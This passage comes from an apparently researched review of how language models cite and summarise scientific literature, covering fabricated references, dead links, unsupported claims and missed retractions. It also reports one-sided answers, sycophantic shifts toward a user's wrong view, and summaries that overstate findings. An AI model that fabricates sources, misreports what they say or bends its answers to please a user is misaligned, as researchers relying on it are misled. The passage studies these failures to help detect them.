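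Models also fabricate references more often on obscure subjects, for the same reason. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Linardon and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o for references on mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of those on major depression, but 28% to 29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites Niimi's (2025) similar finding that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. Going from 10 citations to 100 therefore helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

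The wording of a request can also affect whether the references are real. Naser suggests that a model trained to be helpful may supply plausible references even when it has little information. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model with good information on only five papers had to either list too few or cite some it wasn't confident existed.

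### Ten models without search

Naser's March 2026 audit tested ten small and mid-sized models that could not search. The prompts covered about 25 topics in each of four fields: structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. Software compared the resulting 69,557 citations with three scholarly databases and scored each match from 0 to 100. The title counted for 60% of the score, and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser's headline rates count citations scoring below 80 as hallucinations, while a more lenient version counts only those below 65.

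| Model | Unmatched, strict rule | Unmatched, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

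The strict rates mostly count garbled citations of real papers. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79, and 71 of them were real. The looser rates are therefore closer to the true share of fabricated references, though even they count many corrupted versions of real titles. Only about 2.5% of all the citations resembled nothing in the databases. A researcher who can't find a cited paper should search for a few words of its title before deciding that it doesn't exist.

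Under the strict rule, the models failed on 26.6% of citations in AI and language processing and 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the research is published in subscription journals and appears less in training text. They also did worse when the prompt asked for recent advances (74.1% unmatched) than when it asked for the most influential papers (55.0%), and this held for all ten models.

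These last two figures are hard to reconcile with the table, because both are higher than the overall strict rate of 42%. The overall rate must also include other citations with a lower rate. Those citations may come from a separate set of prompts, in which the models chose papers from a supplied list. If so, the table understates how often these models fail when they cite papers from memory.

Naser also argues that asking models for citations causes them to fabricate, because they gave no citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any. But those prompts explicitly told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

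Newer models were not always better. The strict rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5. Naser left out the largest models, so the audit provides little evidence about the strongest systems.

Running the same prompt several times is an easy way to filter citations, because errors vary from run to run while well-learned references recur. Database searches confirmed 28.6% of the citations that a model gave in only one of three runs, and 88.9% of those it gave in at least two. Comparing the answers of different models also works. The searches confirmed 16.5% of titles that only one model gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave.

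The references a model has learned well are the famous ones. The real papers in the audit had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. The filter will therefore throw out some real but little-known papers, which on a contested question may include the critics' replies.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. Given one confirmed and one unmatched reference from a model not included in its training, it correctly identifies the unmatched one about 83% of the time. Unmatched references tend to list fewer authors and rarely include "et al." The classifier is accurate enough to decide which references to check first, but not to replace looking them up.

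### What search and automatic checking repair

A model with search could copy web addresses from its input, but it doesn't always do so. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses that ten systems gave in answer to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. It counted an address as dead if it didn't load, and as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Between 5% and 18% of addresses were dead, and between 3% and 13% were invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed.

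Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research was the worst, with 18.5% of its web addresses dead and 13.3% invented. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1% dead and 3.5% invented, so most of its dead links pointed to pages that had since disappeared. The other eight systems, search-enabled versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5, invented between 3.0% and 8.8% of their addresses.

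Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of the web addresses they cite than ordinary models with search do, 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from one of them, Gemini. The other, from OpenAI, did better than the average for ordinary models with search.

In a second test, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from experts in 32 fields, and between 4.2% and 9.4% of the web addresses they cited were dead. The rate varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it reached 17.4% in medicine.

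Some models can avoid most dead links if they have a tool to check them. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a program, urlhealth, that checks whether an address is live, dead or probably invented. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept suggesting addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. When the team opened a sample of these in a browser, 89% were live or blocked.

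Complete bibliographic entries are harder to get right. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search, for the full entries of 931 real papers in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The prompt gave only the title and one or two authors. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. Most of the errors were missing fields (10.1% of all fields), which are less harmful than invented ones (1.8%).

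Even with search, the models were more accurate on famous papers. They got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. They had searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so the problem was how they used the results. Gemini 3 Flash did much better than the others on recent papers, with 83.4% against about 55% for Claude and 57% for GPT-5.

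The remedy here is to take the citation details from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool, clibib, that fetches the publisher's record, and had each model revise its entry to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

The test favors the tool in two ways. The answer key came largely from the same tool, and in this version the researchers supplied the correct paper's address or identifier, which a user whose model has found the wrong paper won't have. When GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves, 69.2% and 70.4% of their entries were fully correct, which is still a large improvement.

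### Does the source support the sentence?

A citation can link to a real page that doesn't support the claim. In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested for this separately from whether the link works, in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models write research reports with citations, then split the reports into sentences and fetched every cited page. A language model judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence citing it. The table gives the results for the 11 commercial models.

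| Model | Page loads | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
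| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The three open models (OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large) often failed to produce a cited report at all.

GPT-5 Mini had the lowest rate of unmatched references in Naser's audit but has the lowest support rate here. Claude Haiku 4.5 was last in that audit and is second here. Recalling a reference from memory and accurately reporting what a page says are evidently different skills, so a model's record on one is a poor guide to the other.

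The true support rates may be somewhat higher than these. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation was never meant to cover. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues describe, because the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which 130 questions can't yield.

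When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages still loaded and were on topic more than 92% of the time. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many passages to combine. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Researchers who ask for a more thorough report may well make it less accurate.

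Other benchmarks give different results. According to Rao and colleagues, systems in the original DeepResearch Bench study (2025) had citation accuracy of 78% to 94%, while the best system on DRACO, a benchmark from February 2026, scored only 65% on citation quality.

Some of this spread arises because benchmarks count different things. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a citation supporting them. If a report makes ten such claims, cites three of them correctly and leaves seven without a source, its precision is 100% and its recall is 30%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 100% precision even though most of the claims have no source.

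Software can also check whether a source supports a claim, but less reliably than it checks links. Rao and colleagues cite SemanticCite (2025), which classifies support with 84% accuracy. At that rate, it would misclassify about 16 citations in a report with 100. Rao and colleagues also cite CiteGuard (2026), which scores 68% on matching claims to the right papers, compared with 70% for people.

### Where a claim loses its source

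In August 2026, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues) traced citation errors through three open-source deep research systems. Each system divides the work among several agents, which are separate uses of a language model, each with its own instructions. Searchers condense the pages that a search returns, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. Each agent mostly sees what the previous one wrote, so an error can pass from one to the next.

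To find where an error began, the team compared a badly supported sentence in the final report with the input the orchestrator had received. If the input supported the sentence and the citations matched, the orchestrator had not introduced the error, so the team repeated the comparison for the agent that had supplied the input. They continued until they found a faulty step or reached the original page.

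Summarising one page at a time was fairly reliable. MS-Agent's searcher, which runs on GPT-5 nano, made mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences, and TrajectoryKit's, which runs on gpt-oss-20b, made mistakes in 14.9%. The searcher in Nvidia's AI-Q summarised all the pages for a query together and made mistakes in 62.0%. AI-Q's researcher, which runs on the small Nemotron Nano 30B, made mistakes in 70.8%. This fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that support for claims falls as the amount of material grows.

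AI-Q's orchestrator, which runs on GPT-5.2, had a lower error rate of 30.9%, yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were traced to it. One reason is that many faulty notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing works backwards and stops at the first fault, so if both the orchestrator and an earlier agent made a mistake, the error is attributed to the orchestrator.

About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were citation errors, in which the claim matched the notes but its source was missing or wrong. In one report, the orchestrator took a statement about Berkshire Hathaway's holdings from a note that correctly cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter, but dropped the citation. In another, it took figures on central banks' reserves from one World Bank document and cited a different one. Both claims could be true, but a reader who checked the cited World Bank document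 would not find the figures there.

The most worrying errors pick up real citations along the way. In one example, a searcher's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with civilian users, a claim that appeared on none of the pages. The researcher repeated the claim and attached real news articles about the office. The orchestrator then restated it more vaguely, with three real links. Both later agents had reported their input faithfully, so finding the error required checking the original articles rather than comparing the final report with the notes.

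Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes, which raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The second added a sentence to the instructions telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, which raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard errors of about 4 points, so they need replication.

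The error labels are also uncertain, because they come from GPT-5 mini, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. The orchestrators in the stronger systems ran on more capable models than most of the other agents, so the study can't separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of its model.

### Retracted papers

In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to score the quality of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the articles got high scores. The researchers also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted articles was true, and it answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

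These results leave open whether the model had no information about the retractions or had it and didn't mention it. Thelwall's April 2026 follow-up therefore tested three open models without search: GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. The models were given the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent articles from the earlier set, all retracted well before the models' training data ended, and were asked whether each article had been retracted. GPT OSS answered no for 82% of them, Gemma for 84% and DeepSeek for 88%. All three were wrong about the same 125 articles.

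This result may slightly understate the models' ability to identify retractions. The prompt instructed them to answer from the title and abstract, and many of the wrong answers said only that the text gave no sign of a retraction. But the articles were famous cases, so results for ordinary retracted papers would probably be worse. Even the correct answers often included false details. For example, Gemma's answer about a retracted paper on near-ambient superconductivity gave data fabrication and poor reproducibility as the reasons, which was not what the official notice said.

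The three models rarely reported a retraction that hadn't happened. When given the full text of articles from eight journals, they did so in 55 cases, or about 0.1% of their usable answers. Some of these answers included long, entirely fictitious retraction notices.

Asking a model to look for serious flaws is no substitute, because it can flag so many papers that the warning doesn't identify the unsound ones. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published articles contained clear methodological errors, Gemma flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT OSS flagged 58% to 95%.

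Thelwall did not test models with search, which could look up retraction notices, so the newest systems may do much better if they check for them. A researcher can also check a paper's status on the publisher's page or in Retraction Watch's database of withdrawn papers.

However, this check covers only the cited paper. The nudging meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues passes it even though its data include discredited studies. To find those, someone has to check each included study.

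## What does a model do when the studies disagree?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, models often presented only one side of a debate and stated findings more broadly than the original papers did. Their answers also changed with the wording of the question, the order of the search results and the opinion the user expressed. These effects vary a lot between models, and some recent models resist some of them.

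### What a good synthesis has to do

A reviewer combining studies that disagree has to give better studies more weight, notice when several papers use the same data, and report any uncertainty that remains. For nudging, that means reporting the whole range of corrected averages and mentioning that they all come from one database.

Overlooking shared data can ruin a synthesis even if everything else in it is right. Suppose ten studies each have a Bayes factor of 2, meaning that each doubles the odds that an effect exists. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a reader who began at even odds should end up 99.9% sure. But if all ten analyse one dataset in much the same way, the last nine add almost nothing. The odds may then only double, and the same reader should be 67% sure.

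Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. If n equally precise estimates all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is worth only this many independent estimates:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each independent estimate doubles the odds, ten independent papers would multiply them by 1,024. With a correlation of 0.5, the ten papers count as only 1.8 independent estimates and would multiply the odds by about 3.5. Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the ten to 5.3 and the multiplier to about 38. A model that reads only abstracts will often lack the information to make this adjustment, because an abstract may not say who else has used the data. Whether models notice shared data without prompting seems largely untested.

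### Counting papers as votes

Consensus is a search tool that answers questions from academic papers. With some answers it shows a "Consensus Meter", a coloured bar giving the share of papers that answer yes, possibly, mixed or no. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes a test of the tool in September 2025, mostly in its free mode, which summarises the abstracts of up to ten papers. When the tester asked whether ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, can treat cancer, the written answer was that there wasn't enough evidence in humans, but the meter above it showed mostly yes.

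Suppose eight of ten papers report that a drug slows tumours in mice or cell cultures, and the other two, both small trials in patients, find no benefit. The meter would show 80% yes, although the only evidence from patients is negative, because it counts every paper equally, whatever its quality and whatever it studied. The McGill Office for Science and Society found similarly skewed meters for fentanyl absorption through the skin, craniosacral therapy for chronic pain, and essential oils for memory.

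Vote counting can also hide a real effect. Suppose a treatment works, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. If ten such studies are run, there is about an 85% chance that fewer than half will report an effect, and adding more studies of the same size makes this outcome even more likely. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by pooling the studies' estimates, so small studies that are inconclusive individually can give a clear answer together. It is still vulnerable to selective publication, as the nudge database showed.

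Repeating a search on Consensus could change the emphasis too. When the tool was asked three times how safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is in pregnancy, its first two answers reported concerns about the child's neurodevelopment without mentioning that the illness the mother was treating might explain the association. Only the third answer mentioned this. Two of the answers cited "some studies" that found no increased risk of low birth weight, while the other cited large studies and systematic reviews for the same finding. A reader who ran the search once would not know that the answer could have been more reassuring.

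### How often answers give only one side

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI search systems on 303 questions and reported results as of 27 August 2025. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out the arguments on contentious issues. The debate questions lean towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

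The audit split each answer into statements. For the debate questions, a language model labelled each statement as agreeing with the slant of the question, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained both a statement that agreed and one that disagreed. The model also rated how confident each answer's language sounded, from 1 to 5. An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and rated 5.

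To check citations, the model compared every statement with the text of every listed source. Citation accuracy, or precision, is the share of the answer's citations that are correct. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting links that the answer cites, where a link pairs a statement with a source that supports it. If an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and there are ten supporting links, its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

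| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements no source supports | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
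| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |

All six systems, including the ordinary search modes of You.com, BingChat and Perplexity, gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. Perplexity's ordinary search mode did so on over 83%. Deep research reduced the problem somewhat, at least for GPT-5 and Perplexity, but came nowhere near eliminating it.

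A cautious tone did not indicate balance. Copilot's answers were the most one-sided in the table, but none counted as overconfident, so a reader who relies on hedged language to spot a fair summary would have trusted them. Perplexity's ordinary search sounded very confident in more than 90% of its answers to debate questions.

The definition of one-sidedness is lenient, since a single opposing sentence keeps an answer from counting as one-sided. Even so, GPT-5's deep research answers, which averaged about 142 statements, included no statement supporting at least one of the sides in over half of the debates. The definition is harsh on answers made up entirely of neutral statements, which also count as one-sided. This may have inflated the figures for Copilot and Gemini, since less than 15% of their statements addressed the question.

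The citation figures deserve more caution. For GPT-5's deep research mode, three measures of different things are all exactly 87.5%, and the share of unsupported statements is exactly the remaining 12.5%, so a copying error is possible. Perplexity's numbers are hard to reconcile with each other. At the reported rates, an average answer from its deep research mode would contain three or four correct citations, but only about one answer in six would contain a relevant statement that any source supports. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text of the paper. GPT-5 also did most of the judging, including of its own answers, and its judgments of whether a source supports a statement correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62).

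### Asking from the other side

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also asked GPT-5's deep research mode why we should ban bottled water, and then why we should not. Each report mostly argued the side that the question favoured. The report against a ban said that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, that one university's ban had led to 8.5% more plastic bottles in its waste, and that a ban would cost jobs. These could all be fair points, and someone who read only that report might well conclude that the case for a ban was weak.

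They describe this as sycophantic. That may be a little unfair to the model, because someone who asks why we should ban bottled water has in effect asked for the arguments for a ban. The criticism also rests on a single pair of questions. But researchers phrase questions like this without meaning to ask for only one side. For example, "How does social media harm teenagers?" sounds like an ordinary research question, but it assumes that social media harms them, which is the point in dispute.

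Changing a single word in a question can change a model's answer. When the McGill tester asked Consensus about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that applies suction to the skin, the answer was favourable. When the question was about the "scientific consensus" on cupping, the answer was that there was too little high-quality evidence, and it cited different papers. Checking the citations in the first answer would not have revealed the problem, because the wording had changed the evidence as well as the tone. A researcher can test for this by wording the question to favour each side in turn and comparing the sources, or by having two models argue the opposing sides.

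More balance isn't always better, because an answer can present a settled question as if the evidence were evenly divided, which is called false balance. The same McGill test asked eight platforms about the benefits of homeopathy for respiratory infections. There are none, and most platforms did well, but ChatGPT left the user to choose between homeopaths and the scientific consensus, and Microsoft 365 Copilot listed "reported benefits". DeepTRACE would have scored ChatGPT's answer as the balanced one, because the audit did not assess whether answers were right.

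### What difference the order of results makes

A search agent decides which results to open and when it has seen enough, so the ranking of the results can affect its conclusion. Xiao and Yu isolated this effect in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) by using small fictional worlds, so that models could not answer from memory. In one world, models were asked who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three short documents named the right person, two named the wrong one and fifteen named neither.

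The agent's first search returned one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral document. Xiao and Yu ran each world twice, swapping only the positions of the right and wrong documents. In a separate comparison without searching, they put the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt and varied which came first. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model adopted the wrong answer when a document supporting it came first.

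| Model | While searching | All evidence supplied | Declined to choose while searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
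| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |

The order of results affected nine of the ten models while they searched. Too many of Fable 5's responses were missing to be sure of even the direction of the effect. When the models had all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect of order.

The experiment's design explains part of the contrast. The agents had three tool calls each, and every search or opened document used one. An agent that searched once and opened one document for each candidate had used all its calls and seen a tie, whereas a model given all five documents had enough evidence to find that the right answer led by three to two. In a run that Xiao and Yu print in full, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched once, opened one document for each candidate and replied that the sources conflicted. That seems the right reply, and it helps explain why several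 models so often declined to choose. Xiao and Yu say that the two conditions differ in more than the order. So the experiment shows that agents with little evidence rely on whatever comes first, but not how strong this tendency would be in a long search.

Opening the opposing document helped some models much more than others. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 adopted that answer in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the document supporting the right answer, and in none of the 58 trials in which it did. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the document supporting the right answer in 193 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. A record of an agent opening papers from both sides is therefore weak evidence that it weighed them.

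A researcher who already has the main papers on each side could supply them all at once instead of letting the agent find them. The experiment gives some support for this, but its documents were typically only 17 or 18 words long. Full papers are much longer, and Onweller and colleagues found that models cite less accurately as they gather more material.

### When the user disagrees with the evidence

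Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to believe or want. Two studies from 2026 tested it on scientific questions and seem to contradict each other.

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (March 2026), Koneru, Joe and colleagues tested 19 small and mid-sized open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, an official report whose authors rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. The models had to choose the correct rating. In some conditions, a user pushed for a wrong rating by stating a belief, questioning the right answer or claiming that researchers disagreed with it.

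The claim about other researchers often lowered accuracy sharply. When the models saw only the climate claim, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only slightly, from 31.8% to 28.3%, but it fell to 14.7% when the user merely questioned the rating. The next table shows the results for the claim about other researchers as the models received more of the assessment's text.

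| Model | Claim only | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus explanation of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Describing the evidence made Llama and Gemma easier to sway, and describing its gaps made them even easier to sway. Koneru and colleagues suggest that uncertainty on its own lets the model reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. This is a problem for contested questions, because an honest summary of almost any study includes limitations that a partisan could seize on. The results in the last column look better, but the models still got many answers wrong there, even though the explanation of confidence often states the rating outright.

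These accuracies reflect how easily answers changed more than the models' knowledge. Answering "high" every time would score 53.9%. The tiny Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% both with and without the pressure, perhaps because it gave nearly the same answer regardless. Each pressure message also ended by asking the model to "rate it accordingly", so some models may have been following that instruction rather than agreeing.

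*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) reported that models did not shift to false balance when a user expressed doubt. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, with answers in prose. The answers were rated near the maximum for how faithfully they stated the consensus, however sceptical the user was. On climate, Llama used phrases asserting the consensus nearly three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen used them moderately more often but softened its tone, and Mistral's use of them did not change.

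Both results can be true, even for models with the same name and size. Cheon asked about facts, such as whether humans have caused most of the warming since 1950, while Koneru and colleagues asked how strong the evidence for a claim is. A model can keep saying that humans cause warming while lowering its rating of the evidence for one regional impact. A model answering in prose can also acknowledge the user's doubt and then reject it, which it can't do in a one-letter reply. Cheon's users also expressed scepticism, while users in the earlier study asked for a particular wrong rating.

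Cheon's models were also less steady than his main result suggests. Over five turns of increasing pressure, Llama's statements of climate facts weakened while its rebuttals of climate myths became firmer. On vaccines, its rebuttals of myths weakened slightly after even a single sceptical message. Mistral seems to have stayed steady for a different reason, which may be that it barely detected the user's doubt. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical, and they were right every time for Llama and Qwen but at most 72% of the time for Mistral.

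Koneru and colleagues' setting is the closer match to a disputed literature, where the argument is usually about how much the evidence shows. But both studies used small models, and evidence on stronger ones is mixed. In another part of their November experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user add a wrong guess to the question and ask the agent to check it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol lost 43.5 and 42.0 percentage points, Qwen3-Next lost 34.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost between 15 and 22.

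The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong mainly because their searches found the opposing documents much less often. If an agent puts the user's suggested name into its query, a keyword search will favour documents containing that name, which may partly explain the difference. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened the opposing documents but sometimes followed the user anyway. An instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but lowered it by 10.5 points for MiniMax, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents. Users' expectations can influence a model's data analysis as well as its searches.

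### Summaries that say more than the study

Researchers often argue about the qualifications on a finding. In the nudging dispute, both camps could accept that automatic enrolment raised saving among employees at one firm, but they could not both accept the broader claim that nudges increase saving.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a result: dropping the quantity, so that a result about certain patients becomes one about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation. They began testing the older models in 2024 and tested the newer ones in March 2025.

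Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts they summarized. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Depending on the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 69% to 73% of cases and DeepSeek in 26% to 67%. Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

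Prompting ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies backfired, raising the number of its medical summaries with a broad conclusion from 65 to 80. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the output) to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but ordinary chat interfaces don't usually offer that setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. They report that the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations. This figure is an odds ratio (4.85), so the difference in frequency is smaller than "five times" suggests. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a broad generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the experts' rate.

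Not every case Peters and Chin-Yee counted is a mistake, since many careful writers use the present tense for a well-supported result. Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original text, which is reasonable because a summary is supposed to convey what the text says. But they did not assess whether the broader claims were justified, so their percentages can't be read as rates of false statements.

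No one seems to have directly repeated the study with newer models. The closest evidence is from November 2026, when *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six frontier systems on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked separately, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that 98% of the questions were still unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models also overstated what related papers had established, though they recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check them against the full texts.

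The problem was therefore more in the writing than in the judgement. When Zyskind assembled the answer from Astra's separate judgements instead of letting it write freely, its rate of clear reporting rose from 8% to 95%. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between what they judged and what they wrote. A researcher might get a better answer by asking the model whether each paper settles the question before asking for a summary.

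Models may also read scientific prose too generously. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpreted generics, unquantified statements such as "children like sweets". It found that the models rated scientific conclusions and generics higher than both groups of people did. This may be why the models' summaries contain so many generics.

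A model's confidence in a finding can also depend on which part of the paper it reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model in May and found that in some fields it rated a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. A model that can't get past a paywall has only the abstract, so it may sound more certain about that paper than about one it has read in full. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that literature tools report how much a summary leaves out and whether the reader can recover it.

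### Agents that ignored their own results

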